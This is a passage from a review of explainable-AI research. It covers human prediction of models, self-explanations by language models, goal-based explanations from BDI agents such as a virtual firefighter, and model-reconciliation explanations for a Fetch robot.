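| Two features, hidden weights | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
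| Eight features, hidden weights | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |
| No model | | | $331,000 | |

People were clearly better at predicting the model when they could see two weights, but not when they could see eight. The group that saw eight weights had a larger average error than the groups with hidden weights. The researchers made this comparison only after looking at the data, but their second experiment gave the same result.

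Even the best group's error of $132,000 is rather large, since anyone who did the two-feature sum correctly would have come within $50,000 of the rounded prediction. Many participants must have estimated by eye or made mistakes, although the formula was on the screen and needed only two multiplications.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also expected people to stay closer to the predictions of a small, visible model than to those of a large, hidden one, but they found no significant difference. Participants who could see the two-feature model rated their confidence in it a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than participants with the hidden eight-feature model rated theirs. Following the model more closely would have helped, because its average error on these apartments was about $180,000, well below that of any group of participants.

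The second experiment repeated the test on 750 new participants with all the prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. The results were nearly the same, except that the difference in confidence disappeared.

### Missing the model's mistakes

One hope for readable models is that people will notice their mistakes. To test this, the researchers ended each session with two apartments that the models overpriced. One was invented, with a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature formula gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom even when little space is left for anything else.

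People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The group with two visible weights gave an average estimate of $1.48 million, almost exactly the model's price, compared with $1.25 million in the group with eight hidden weights. The second experiment showed the same pattern. The invented apartment has no true selling price, so nobody can calculate how wrong these estimates were.

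The other apartment was a real one with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, while the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. For this apartment, the groups' estimates differed from their model's prediction by similar amounts, but participants who could see the weights estimated the selling price less accurately. Participants with no model did better than those with one.

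In the third experiment, 999 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard about any model, and revised their estimates afterwards. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model's price. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway, which gives a *weight of advice* of 0.5. Weight of advice also did not differ significantly between the small visible model and the large hidden one. But seeing the model's weights no longer made people worse at correcting its mistakes, perhaps because people had already looked carefully at each apartment.

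The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model. The researchers no longer asked participants to guess its prediction, in case that guess had pulled their own estimates towards the model's. Half the participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, the average estimate for the 726-square-foot apartment was $1.43 million with visible weights and $1.32 million with hidden ones. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million.

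Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible numbers overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment. The effect of the warning fits that explanation, but they didn't record what participants looked at or thought about, so it remains a guess. Before the first experiment, they had raised another possible explanation, that people follow a model more readily when they understand how it reaches its answer. A warning could counteract that too. Either way, they suggest asking people for their own estimate first and showing the weights only on request.

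The experiments tested laypeople doing a short task for a few dollars, but a judge or doctor who used the same model for years might learn its weak points. The participants with the two-feature model also knew six facts that the model didn't use, which gave them a reason to overrule it. The visible weights did help the researchers, who noticed how much a bathroom added to the predicted price and used this to design the apartment that would fool the model. That supports Rudin's claim that readable models make faults easier to find, at least for someone examining the whole model. It gives less support to the hope that a person using the model on one case will notice the fault in time.

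### How much calculation people can manage

Most people know something about housing, so participants could partly guess the model's predicted price without using its weights. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) avoided this in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* by using invented data with features named only by letters. They asked 1,000 people to run a decision tree, a logistic regression and a tiny neural network. The tree appeared as a flow chart. For the other two, people followed a worksheet that set out every multiplication and addition.

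Participants then saw the same input with one number slightly changed, and had to give the new output without filling in the worksheet again. Half the correct answers were yes and half were no, so random guessing would be right half the time. The table covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had made a full effort.

| Model | Right on the first input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
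|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did best with the tree. For the neural network, their answers on the changed input were no better than chance. The logistic regression result counts against the common assumption that small linear models are easy to follow. If everyone who couldn't run the model guessed at random, a score of 64 per cent would mean that only about 27 per cent could run it, even though the tasks had at most five features and came with a worksheet. The same estimate for the tree is 54 per cent. Both estimates are rough, since some people will have made a slip instead of guessing.

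Slack and colleagues also tested whether the amount of calculation explains the difficulty. They counted every operation a computer performs when it runs the model on one input, including arithmetic and true-or-false checks. Each question in a tree adds three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path ends there, and choosing a branch. In their example, an input that reached its answer at the fifth level of the tree took 17 operations, and one that reached it at the tenth level took 32.

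People took longer when a model required more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. For trees, accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose, but the other two kinds of model showed no clear trend. Slack and colleagues also cite six earlier studies, with 900 participants in total, in which more complicated sets of rules took people longer to use but had no significant effect on their accuracy. The number of operations therefore seems to predict how long people will need better than it predicts whether they will succeed.

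Participants consistently failed on the largest neural networks. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, but they tested no tree or regression of that size, so the failures could have come from the number of steps or from something specific to neural networks, such as having to carry results from one layer to the next.

### Models that nobody can work through

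People can sometimes predict a model without being able to run it by learning how it tends to behave. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, tested this on a neural network that answers questions about photographs, a task called visual question answering (VQA). The network had some regular faults. For example, when asked the colour of a small object, it might name the main colour of the picture.

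Each of 280 online workers saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", paired with 100 different images. Some workers predicted whether the network would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer from a list of 1,000. The workers practiced on the first 50 images and were tested on the last 50.

Practice with immediate feedback raised workers' accuracy at predicting the network's exact answer from 21 to 51 per cent. Always giving the network's most common answer to each question would have scored 31 per cent, so the trained workers had learned more than which answers were most common. When workers only had to predict whether the network would succeed or fail, feedback raised their accuracy from 63 to about 76 per cent.

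Explanations made no significant difference to either task. The researchers tried three kinds, with and without feedback: bars showing the network's confidence in its five leading answers, without naming the answers; maps of the parts of the image and question it gave most weight to; and Grad-CAM, which also highlights regions of an image. Because they spread the 280 workers over many combinations, they could have missed a small benefit.

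The confidence bars may have contained too little information. A small neural network trained on the five confidence scores correctly predicted success or failure only 61 per cent of the time, barely better than the 58 per cent from always predicting success. Trained on the scores for all 1,000 answers, it reached 81 per cent. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried the tasks themselves and found it easy to imagine patterns in the image maps that weren't there.

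Other explanations have done better. For *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal collected over 2,100 responses and separated the effect of an explanation from what people could already predict. LIME, which fits a small linear model around one case, improved forward and counterfactual predictions on tabular data. Explanation by prototypes, which compares a case with typical examples, improved counterfactual predictions on text and tabular data. LIME may have helped more than highlighted regions because its scores refer to named columns, whereas people shown a highlighted region must work out what in it mattered.

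### Language models that explain their own answers

A language model can explain its own answer, and a reader can try to use that explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions. The most recent results on whether this works are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five language models, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, as *simulators* that stand in for the human reader. The simulators predicted the behaviour of two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), once from a transcript alone and once with the Qwen model's explanation added.

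The explanations gave no improvement for either Qwen model. After further training, the Qwen models' explanations helped the weaker simulators but made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models' confident claims about which specific changes would alter their behaviour were often wrong. Other work from 2026 that the paper cites did find a benefit, possibly because it used different tasks.

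The kind of explanation also affects how useful it is for prediction. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares written descriptions of which parts of the input mattered most with reasons written by the model itself. According to the review of this work in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), the model's own reasons were substantially more useful for prediction. The review also describes 2025 research on longer generated answers, in which explanations helped more on tasks that require a skill than on tasks that require knowledge.

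Much of this work builds on *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), which defined *counterfactual simulatability* for explanations in ordinary language. The paper's example is a model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. Suppose a program then generates four related questions, about penguins, ostriches, robins and bats. The explanation implies "yes" for the three birds but nothing about bats, so the test drops the bat question. If the model answers "yes" for robins and "no" for penguins and ostriches, someone relying on the explanation would predict one of the three answers correctly.

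That fraction is the explanation's *precision*:

precision = (predictions that match the model's answers) ÷ (questions for which the explanation implies an answer)

The second measure, *generality*, is about how varied those questions are:

generality = 1 − (average similarity between pairs of the questions)

One way to measure similarity is to divide the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can penguins fly?" and "Can robins fly?" share one word out of three, as do all the other pairs of bird questions, so the generality is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Precision and generality are both necessary measures because an explanation can be precise about a narrow set of questions and useless for others. In Chen and colleagues' results, the two were almost uncorrelated.

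The experiments tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, and on choosing the better of two replies to an online post. On the yes-or-no questions, human readers achieved a precision of about 77 per cent with GPT-3.5's explanations and 81 to 84 per cent with GPT-4's. Average generality, measured by word overlap, was 0.66. Explanations written before the answer were about as precise as those written after it. On the choice between replies, precision was 85 to 86 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 92 to 93 per cent for GPT-4, and average generality was 0.90. But GPT-4 replaced the human readers on that task, so it may have predicted its own answers well partly because it had the same knowledge and tendencies as the model it was predicting.

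The measure does detect bad explanations. When Chen and colleagues made the models argue for the answer they hadn't chosen, precision on the yes-or-no questions fell from 83 to 38 per cent. People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.01), compared with a correlation of 0.39 between different people's plausibility ratings. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations that people approve of may not make those explanations better for predicting the model.

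### What a correct prediction leaves open

A reader can predict a model well just by knowing the right answers. If a language model gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a reader who knows all the answers will predict it correctly 90 times without an explanation. An explanation can improve this reader's predictions only on the ten questions the model gets wrong, and better models make fewer mistakes. Chen and colleagues had no comparison without explanations, so their precision scores may partly reflect readers' knowledge of the right answers.

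Later researchers therefore run the test twice, once with the explanation and once without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does this with both human users and language models as readers. If readers predict 70 answers out of 100 without the explanation and 74 with it, only the extra four count in its favour. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) also warns the simulator that always predicting the correct answer won't work, because the model makes mistakes. The warning can discourage this strategy, but the simulator still needs a way to tell which questions the model will get wrong.

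An explanation can also reveal the behavior people are being asked to predict. If the campus robot's message begins "I'm not crossing the bridge because", anyone can predict that it won't cross, whatever reason follows. Counterfactual tests avoid this problem by having people predict what the system would do in a different case.

Using a program in place of a person adds another uncertainty. Chen and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's agreement with human readers was 0.49, and the humans' agreement with one another was 0.50. This is good evidence for using GPT-4 on that task, but weaker evidence for using stronger models on other tasks because, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* argues, a language model can bypass the explanation and predict the answer another way. The Qwen results show how much the choice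 of reader can matter, since the same trained explanations helped some simulators and misled others.

A program may also get information from an explanation that no person could use. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model's raw weights, which are perfectly faithful and let a computer reproduce every output, but a person can learn almost nothing by reading them.

Finally, people can predict a model without knowing how it works, as with the campus robot's surrogate tree. The workers who learned how the visual network tended to answer predicted half of its exact answers without being told anything about its internal calculations. For this kind of reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats an explanation's faithfulness and its usefulness to people as separate qualities.

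## A training agent that explains itself by its goals

A trainee in a simulated emergency often needs to know why another character acted as it did, not just what it will do next. Suppose a trainee fire commander orders a virtual firefighter into a burning house, and the firefighter stays outside. It may have misunderstood the order, or it may have rejected it because the house could explode, and its behaviour looks the same in both cases. The commander needs to know the reason to decide whether to speak more clearly or give safer orders.

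In *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2010) developed virtual characters that can answer such questions, and tested the answers on a firefighting task. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. In a BDI agent, a belief is a stored statement about the world, such as "there is a fire". A desire, or goal, is a state that the program works to bring about, and an intention is a plan it has committed to carrying out. All three are entries in a program, so using these words implies no view about machine minds. According to Sado and colleagues, BDI is the most widely used design for agents that plan ahead.

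### Earlier programs that answered "why?"

The basic idea is about forty years older than the firefighter agent. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, moved simulated blocks on a table in response to typed English. It kept a record of which goal each step served, and when a user asked "why did you do that?", it answered with the goal one level up. If a user kept asking why it had lifted a pyramid off a cube, it would answer first that it did so to clear the cube, then that it cleared the cube to move it, and finally that it moved the cube to carry out the user's request.

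MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that recommended antibiotics, applied the idea to a chain of rules. When it prompted a doctor for a test result, the doctor could type WHY, and MYCIN displayed the rule that used the result and the conclusion that the rule would support. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that used that conclusion. The answers could only cite rules, not the reasons behind them. For example, one rule advised against tetracycline for children under eight, but the program didn't record the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth.

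In *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, Harbers, Broekens and colleagues (2010) conclude from such systems that designers have to put in the information that explanations need, even where the program can act without it. They also criticise Debrief, a 1994 program that explained a simulated fighter pilot's actions by working out what the pilot must have believed, without access to the beliefs themselves. This is risky because different reasons can lead to the same action. For example, a firefighter might search a basement on its own initiative or on the commander's orders. Harbers and her colleagues therefore based their explanations on the same goals and beliefs that produce the action.

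### The goal tree

The firefighter's goals form a tree, with the main goal at the top and actions at the bottom. Here is a simplified, invented example.

- Main goal: deal with the incident.
  - Subgoal: check for explosion danger, if the agent believes there may be gas in the house. This takes three actions in order: go to the fire engine (if it believes the explosion meter is there), take the meter, measure the gas.
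  - Subgoal: rescue the victim, if it believes someone is inside. This takes two actions in order: enter the house, carry the victim out.
  - Subgoal: extinguish the fire, if it believes there is a fire. This takes one of two actions: use water, if it believes water is available, or use foam, if it believes there is none.

The program works down the tree to choose an action, and back up the tree to explain one.

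1. The simulation reports a smell of gas, and the program stores the belief that there may be gas in the house.
2. The program compares its beliefs with the conditions under the main goal and adopts the subgoal of checking for explosion danger.
3. It finds that the condition for the first action holds, and the firefighter goes to the fire engine.
4. It logs the action together with the goals above it and the beliefs that triggered them.
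5. When the trainee later asks why the firefighter went to the fire engine, the program looks up the entry and selects part of it as the answer.

The full entry is too long, so the program has to select from it. In full, it would read, "I wanted to deal with the incident, I believed there might be gas, I wanted to check for explosion danger, and I believed the meter was in the fire engine." The trainee already knows the first part and probably some of the rest. In a bigger tree, the list could run to a dozen items. The program can instead give one of three short answers.

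| Answer | Reply | When it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Parent goal | "I wanted to check for explosion danger." | The action could serve several goals. People also go to a fire engine for a hose or a radio. |
| Triggering belief | "I believed the explosion meter was in the fire engine." | The trainee can guess the goal, but doesn't know what the agent knew. |
| Next step | "I wanted to take the explosion meter." | The action is a preparation that achieves little by itself. |

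Even a complete log of goals and beliefs can leave out something that affected the action. In some agent languages, the program's rules form a rule list, so their order matters. If the rescue rule is above the fire rule, the firefighter rescues the victim first, and swapping the rules reverses this. The priority isn't part of any goal or belief, so unless the programmer records it separately, the log will show that there was a victim but not why the rescue came first.

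Interruptions cause a different problem. Suppose the firefighter enters the house to put out the fire, sees a victim, and carries them out. The log correctly records the fire as the reason for entering. A trainee who sees only that reason will miss the change of plan, which is probably the part worth learning from.

### Malle's account of reasons

The case for explaining an agent by its goals and beliefs comes from psychology, particularly Bertram Malle's theory of how people explain behaviour. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior* (Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, 2011) summarises the theory's four modes of explanation. People explain unintentional behaviour by *causes*, as in "she woke up because she heard the alarm". They mostly explain intentional behaviour by *reasons*, which are the beliefs and goals behind the intention. They can also give the *causal history* of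 those reasons, such as the training that taught a firefighter to worry about gas, or the *enabling factors* that made the action possible, such as the firefighter's skill with the meter. Citing the intention alone explains nothing, because "she did it because she intended to" adds no information.

All three of the firefighter's short answers are reasons in Malle's sense. Malle also observed that goals are usually easier to guess from an action than beliefs are. Anyone who sees a firefighter pick up a hose can guess the goal, but the firefighter's beliefs about the water supply are much harder to guess. This suggests that beliefs should often be more informative. But Malle's theory didn't cover when people prefer one kind of reason to the other, so Harbers and her co-workers ran user studies to find out.

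### Which answer people prefer

In Harbers and colleagues' firefighting study, 20 people with no experience of the task read about a house fire and 16 actions of the leading firefighter. For each action, they chose the most useful of four explanations: the parent goal, the goal one level above it, the belief that triggered the action, or the next step. The table gives the percentage of choices each explanation received, grouped by how the action related to its parent goal.

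| Relation to the parent goal | Parent goal | Goal above it | Triggering belief | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of several required actions, in any order (5 actions) | 25 | 16 | 50 | 9 |
| One of several alternatives (4 actions) | 8 | 8 | 85 | 0 |
| One step in a fixed sequence (4 actions) | 43 | 14 | 34 | 10 |
| Required only under some condition (3 actions) | 2 | 2 | 97 | 0 |

Across all 16 actions, people chose the belief about 64 per cent of the time and the parent goal about 21 per cent. They favoured the belief most when it had determined which action the agent took. For example, an agent that wants to extinguish a fire could use either water or foam, so only its belief that there is no water explains why it used foam. When the actions followed a fixed sequence, there was no such choice to explain, and people chose the parent goal slightly more often than the belief.

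Experts gave different answers. Harbers and colleagues also report a study of eight Royal Netherlands Navy instructors, who played through a simulated ship fire and then explained 12 of the characters' actions in their own words. Of their 88 explanations, 62 contained one element and 26 contained two. The researchers could classify every element as either a belief (52) or a goal (62), as expected from Malle's theory. When the instructors then chose explanations from a list, they mostly preferred goals.

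Harbers and colleagues suggest that novices need beliefs because they can't infer them, while experts think about the bigger picture. That may be right, but the two studies' results differ less than they seem to. The novices chose beliefs most often for alternatives and conditional actions, which the instructors did not judge. For steps in a fixed sequence, beliefs made up 28 per cent of the instructors' choices and 34 per cent of the novices'. The gap is large only for actions that could come in any order (13 against 50 per cent), and that comparison is based on three actions in one study and five in the other.

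*User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* (Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, 2010) moved to the familiar task of making pancakes. Thirty people, ten for each kind of explanation, rated how useful explanations of a virtual cook's actions were on a scale from 1 to 5. Parent goals averaged about 3.0, triggering beliefs 2.6 and next steps 2.3. For actions that could come in any order, however, next steps did best, at 3.4. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, people found even the better explanations only moderately useful.

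One reason may be that a single goal or belief is not enough. When the participants could pick any elements from the cook's goal tree, they picked 1.7 on average, often a belief together with a goal. The guidelines paper therefore recommends giving the triggering belief and the parent goal by default. It makes an exception for alternative ways of reaching a goal, where the parent goal can add little to the explanation. For example, "I cycled to the shop because I wanted to buy ingredients" is a better explanation than "I cycled to the shop because I wanted to go to the shop", and it uses the goal one level higher.

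### Children and adults

*Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2017) tested whether age affects which type of explanation people prefer. At a camp for children with type 1 diabetes, 19 children aged 8 to 11 and 19 parents listened to a small humanoid robot describe nine things it had done to help an imaginary boy. The robot gave a belief-based and a goal-based explanation for each action, and participants chose the one that best helped them understand it. For example, the robot had told the boy to take dextrose when his blood sugar was low. The belief-based explanation was that the boy didn't yet know how to correct his blood sugar, and the goal-based explanation was that the robot wanted to teach him to cope with such episodes.

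Both groups preferred goals, with the median child choosing the goal for six of the nine actions and the median adult for seven. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042) but amounts to one action in nine. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that adults care more about the purpose of instruction, or that the children were more motivated to take the robot's point of view, which is needed to understand its beliefs. Every family knew diabetes well, so the overall preference for goals fits the idea that experience with a task makes goals more useful. But the study had no group that knew nothing about diabetes, so it can't confirm this.

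### How much to explain

Those studies mostly compared goals with beliefs. Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024), in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations*, tested the two together by asking 468 people in the UK to rate explanations of 28 actions by a household robot. If the robot had cooked a meal, for instance, the belief was that it was nearly mealtime. On a scale from 1 to 7, median scores work out at 6.0 for a goal and belief together, 5.4 for a belief, 5.1 for a goal and 2.9 for a control that merely restated the action. The difference between beliefs and goals was not significant. The study is the best evidence for the default that Harbers and colleagues had proposed from much smaller studies.

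*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) also provides evidence that single-factor explanations are too short. Participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included *valuings*, Malle's term for reasons that express a liking or preference. A valuing such as "I put rescuing people before saving the building" gives the priority that a log of goals and beliefs leaves out.

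Explanations can also be too long. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, gives the example of an agent that fetched its own staff card in order to get coffee from the office kitchen. A full answer to "why did you fetch your own card?" has six parts:

- it wanted kitchen coffee;
- it had a card of its own;
- a staff card was available;
- Ann, whose office has a coffee machine, was out;
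- it preferred its own card to a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

People who ask "why?" often have an alternative in mind, sometimes because they think the agent's plan is wrong. When someone asks "why your own card instead of a colleague's?", the only two of the six parts that matter are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. Winikoff's algorithm finds them by locating where in the goal tree the paths to the two actions separate. It drops the goals and conditions above that point, since they apply equally to both actions, and keeps what determined the choice. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, full explanations of more than ten parts kept growing with the complexity of the case, while the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length.

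Winikoff then showed people a pancake robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed 104 people's responses. Some saw full explanations, some contrastive ones, and the rest none. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. The gap for the drone was similar but only just statistically significant. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation.

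Contrastive explanations also failed when they were based on the wrong alternative. In one scenario, the explanation compared turning the pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air, so it left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Participants preferred the full explanation there, probably because few of them had been wondering about tossing it.

*Explaining Robot Behaviour*, Kaptein's doctoral thesis, likewise reports that children may follow a robot's suggestions more often when it doesn't explain them. Neither result shows that the explanations were bad. An explanation that gives people reasons to disagree with a machine will sometimes lower their trust in it, which is appropriate when the machine is wrong.

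These studies measured trust, preference and rated usefulness, which are all opinions. They didn't use forward simulation, so they can't show whether hearing the firefighter's reasons helps a trainee predict its next action. Later validation studies in negotiation training and in teamwork between people and agents found that explanations improved understanding, although participants in the negotiation study rated their own understanding.

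Other recent work adapts the explanation to the question or the person asking. *Ex-Plan* (2026) searches an agent's log for the events that ruled out the alternative. For the firefighter, one such event might be the water running out. Hübner and Ricci (2026) generate explanations at several levels of abstraction, because a developer looking for a bug needs details that would distract a user.

### Why the answers are faithful

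The firefighter's answers are faithful because the goals and beliefs in the log are the ones the program used to select the action. If someone deletes the belief that there may be gas, the firefighter no longer goes to fetch the meter. A programmer wrote this dependency into the program, whereas researchers have to search for such dependencies in a neural network.

The programmer still has considerable freedom to shape the explanation. Harbers and colleagues point out that two goal trees can produce the same behaviour but different explanations. Suppose the firefighter puts on breathing apparatus after measuring the gas and before entering the house. The programmer can make this the last step of the gas check or the first step of the rescue. The firefighter does the same things in the same order either way, but its reason for putting on the apparatus changes from dealing with the gas to rescuing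 the victim.

They also suggest adding background beliefs that the agent always holds, because these make explanations more informative without changing what the agent does. A firefighter agent might then cite the belief that fires need oxygen. The program does check for this belief, but the check always passes, and the designer included it only for the explanation. This may be good teaching, but it also means that a faithful report of the program can contain reasons that never affected its behaviour.

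This faithfulness does not carry over to a trained network, because nobody writes goals into it. A network trained to imitate the firefighter might head for the fire engine whenever the simulation reports gas, without anything inside it that corresponds to checking for explosion danger. An engineer could attach the goal tree to this network and print the same answers, but the tree would then be a surrogate, and its goals might play no part in producing the action. Finding out whether a network has learned goals of its own requires evidence from the network.

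Inferring the goals from behaviour is difficult too. Montese, in *Explaining Agent Intentions* (2026), notes that many methods for explaining agents assume a single goal or several independent goals. That assumption fails even for the simple firefighter, because a gas leak can change whether it should deal with the victim or the fire first.

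## A robot that explains a surprising plan

The firefighter's answers assume that the trainee pictures the situation much as the agent does. "I wanted to take the explosion meter" will puzzle a trainee who thinks the firefighter is already holding it. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls this kind of answer a "soliloquy", because the machine explains its plan only in terms of its own model of the task. The paper proposes *model reconciliation*, in which the machine works out where the listener's model differs from its own and corrects the differences that make the plan look wrong.

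*Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) uses the example of Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm and a torso that moves up and down. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives anywhere, or it may tip over. Someone who doesn't know this sees the robot fold itself up for no apparent reason. The paper includes a photograph of a Fetch whose head was fractured in a tipping accident.

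### Planning with two models

A planning program uses a *model* of its task, which here means a written description of the world rather than a trained network. A *state* is the set of facts that hold at one moment, such as "the block is at location 1". An *action* has a cost, *preconditions*, which are facts that must hold before the robot can take it, and *effects*, which are facts it makes true or false. A *plan* is a series of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, and an *optimal* plan has the lowest possible total cost.

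Model reconciliation uses two models. The robot plans with its own model, M_R. The person's model, M_H, describes what the person believes about the robot's abilities, goals and surroundings. M_H is only the robot's estimate, since, as Sreedharan and colleagues put it, there is "no PDDL inside the human's head" (PDDL is a standard language for writing planning problems).

Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan fails there, and let C\*(M) be the cost of the best plan in M. The robot's plan is optimal in M_R. It needs explaining if it isn't optimal in M_H. An explanation E is a set of changes to the person's model after which

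C(π, M_H + E) = C\*(M_H + E)

Every change to the person's model must agree with the robot's model. A plan counts as explained once the person, using the corrected model, could not find a better one.

### The Fetch example

Fetch has to carry a block from one place to another. The two models are the same for picking up and putting down the block, but differ in how the robot moves.

| Action | Robot's model | Person's model |
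|---|---|---|
| Move | Requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | Requires neither |
| Tuck | Tucks the arm and lowers the torso | Only tucks the arm |
| Crouch | Lowers the torso | Lowers the torso |

Chakraborti and colleagues give no costs, so suppose every action has a cost of 1. The person expects the robot to pick up the block, move and put it down, for a total cost of 3. The robot also tucks its arm between picking up the block and moving, which raises the total to 4. The person sees the tuck as wasted effort.

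The person is missing three facts:

- the *arm rule*: Fetch can move only with its arm tucked;
- the *torso rule*: Fetch can move only with its torso lowered;
- the *tucking effect*: tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The robot can reveal any combination of these, which gives eight possible models.

| What the robot reveals | Cost of the best plan in the person's new model | Cost of the robot's plan there | Explained? |
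|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 4 | No |
| Arm rule | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Torso rule | 4 | Fails | No |
| Tucking effect | 3 | 4 | No |
| Arm rule and torso rule | 5 | Fails | No |
| Arm rule and tucking effect | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Torso rule and tucking effect | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| All three | 4 | 4 | Yes |

The smallest explanation is the arm rule by itself. If the robot revealed only the torso rule, its plan would look impossible as well as wasteful, because the person doesn't know that tucking lowers the torso.

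### Explanations that stay valid

Telling the person all three facts is a *model patch explanation*. This always works, but in a realistic task the list could be very long. The arm rule alone is a *minimally complete explanation*, the smallest set of changes to the person's model that makes the plan optimal in it.

A minimally complete explanation can stop working when the person learns more. If the person accepts the arm rule and later reads about the torso rule in the manual, they would expect the robot to tuck, crouch and move, and the original plan would look like a mistake again. A *minimally monotonic explanation* avoids this by giving the smallest set of changes that keeps the plan optimal whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. Sreedharan and colleagues compare the problem to a doctor's, who explains less to patients than to colleagues but still has to avoid contradictions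 as treatment goes on.

In the table, two pairs of facts pass this test, because adding the third fact to either pair leaves the plan optimal. Chakraborti and colleagues give the pair with the torso rule and the tucking effect. This pair doesn't contain the arm rule, so a robot can't always start with the shortest explanation and extend it later into the shortest lasting one. The pair also makes crouching look as good as tucking, since each would cost 4. The definition accepts this tie, which the other pair avoids, but a person might still ask why the robot didn't crouch.

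The method has no way to choose between explanations of the same size, although people prefer some to others. Sreedharan and colleagues cite one of their earlier studies, in which people interpreted logically equivalent explanations differently and tended to prefer those about the effects of actions.

### Searching through the possible models

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts from the person's model and tries sets of changes, smallest first. For each changed model, it computes the best plan and checks whether the robot's plan is equally good. It stops at the first model where this is true. In the Fetch example, it would need to try only single changes.

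To find a minimally monotonic explanation, the program starts from the robot's model and withholds facts. If withholding a set of facts makes the plan stop being optimal, the program skips every larger set that includes them. In the Fetch example, withholding the tucking effect makes the plan fail, so every remaining candidate must reveal it. This rules out revealing only the arm rule, although the plan is optimal in the model that results. The program can withhold either the arm rule or the torso rule, but not both, and it has to reveal the rest.

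Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on three standard planning problems, which involved stacking blocks, delivering packages and driving a planetary rover. They created the person's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's model.

| Problem | Missing facts | Minimally complete: size | Time in seconds | Minimally monotonic: size | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
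| Blocks | 10 | 2–3 | 12–127 | 3–5 | 305–1,101 |
| Rover | 10 | 1–2 | 13–105 | 1–2 | 2,018–3,801 |
| Logistics | 5 | 4–5 | 71–100 | 4–5 | 9–14 |

In the blocks and rover problems, about a fifth of the missing facts was often enough to explain the plan. In logistics, nearly every missing fact mattered, so the method did little to shorten the explanation. Deleting facts at random may also be a poor imitation of real misunderstandings, which probably cluster around things a person has never used.

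The number of possible models doubles with each additional difference, so ten differences give 1,024. In a second set of block problems, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten. The slowest of these searches would take too long for a person waiting beside a robot for an explanation.

The problem is hard because the program has to find a set of changes and also show that no shorter plan exists once the person accepts them. *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* (Sreedharan and Bercher, 2026) calls existing methods "woefully inadequate" and notes that most still search with almost no guidance. It rewrites the task as a game that existing planning programs can solve. One player chooses the changes and carries out the robot's plan. The other wins if that plan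 fails or if a shorter one exists. If the second player can't win, the changes are a valid explanation. In preliminary tests, this version did clearly better than another built for planners that handle uncertain outcomes.

### Studies with people

Sreedharan and colleagues ran two studies based on a search-and-rescue mission. In the mission, a robot inside a damaged building has data on which passages rubble has blocked, while the commander outside has an old map.

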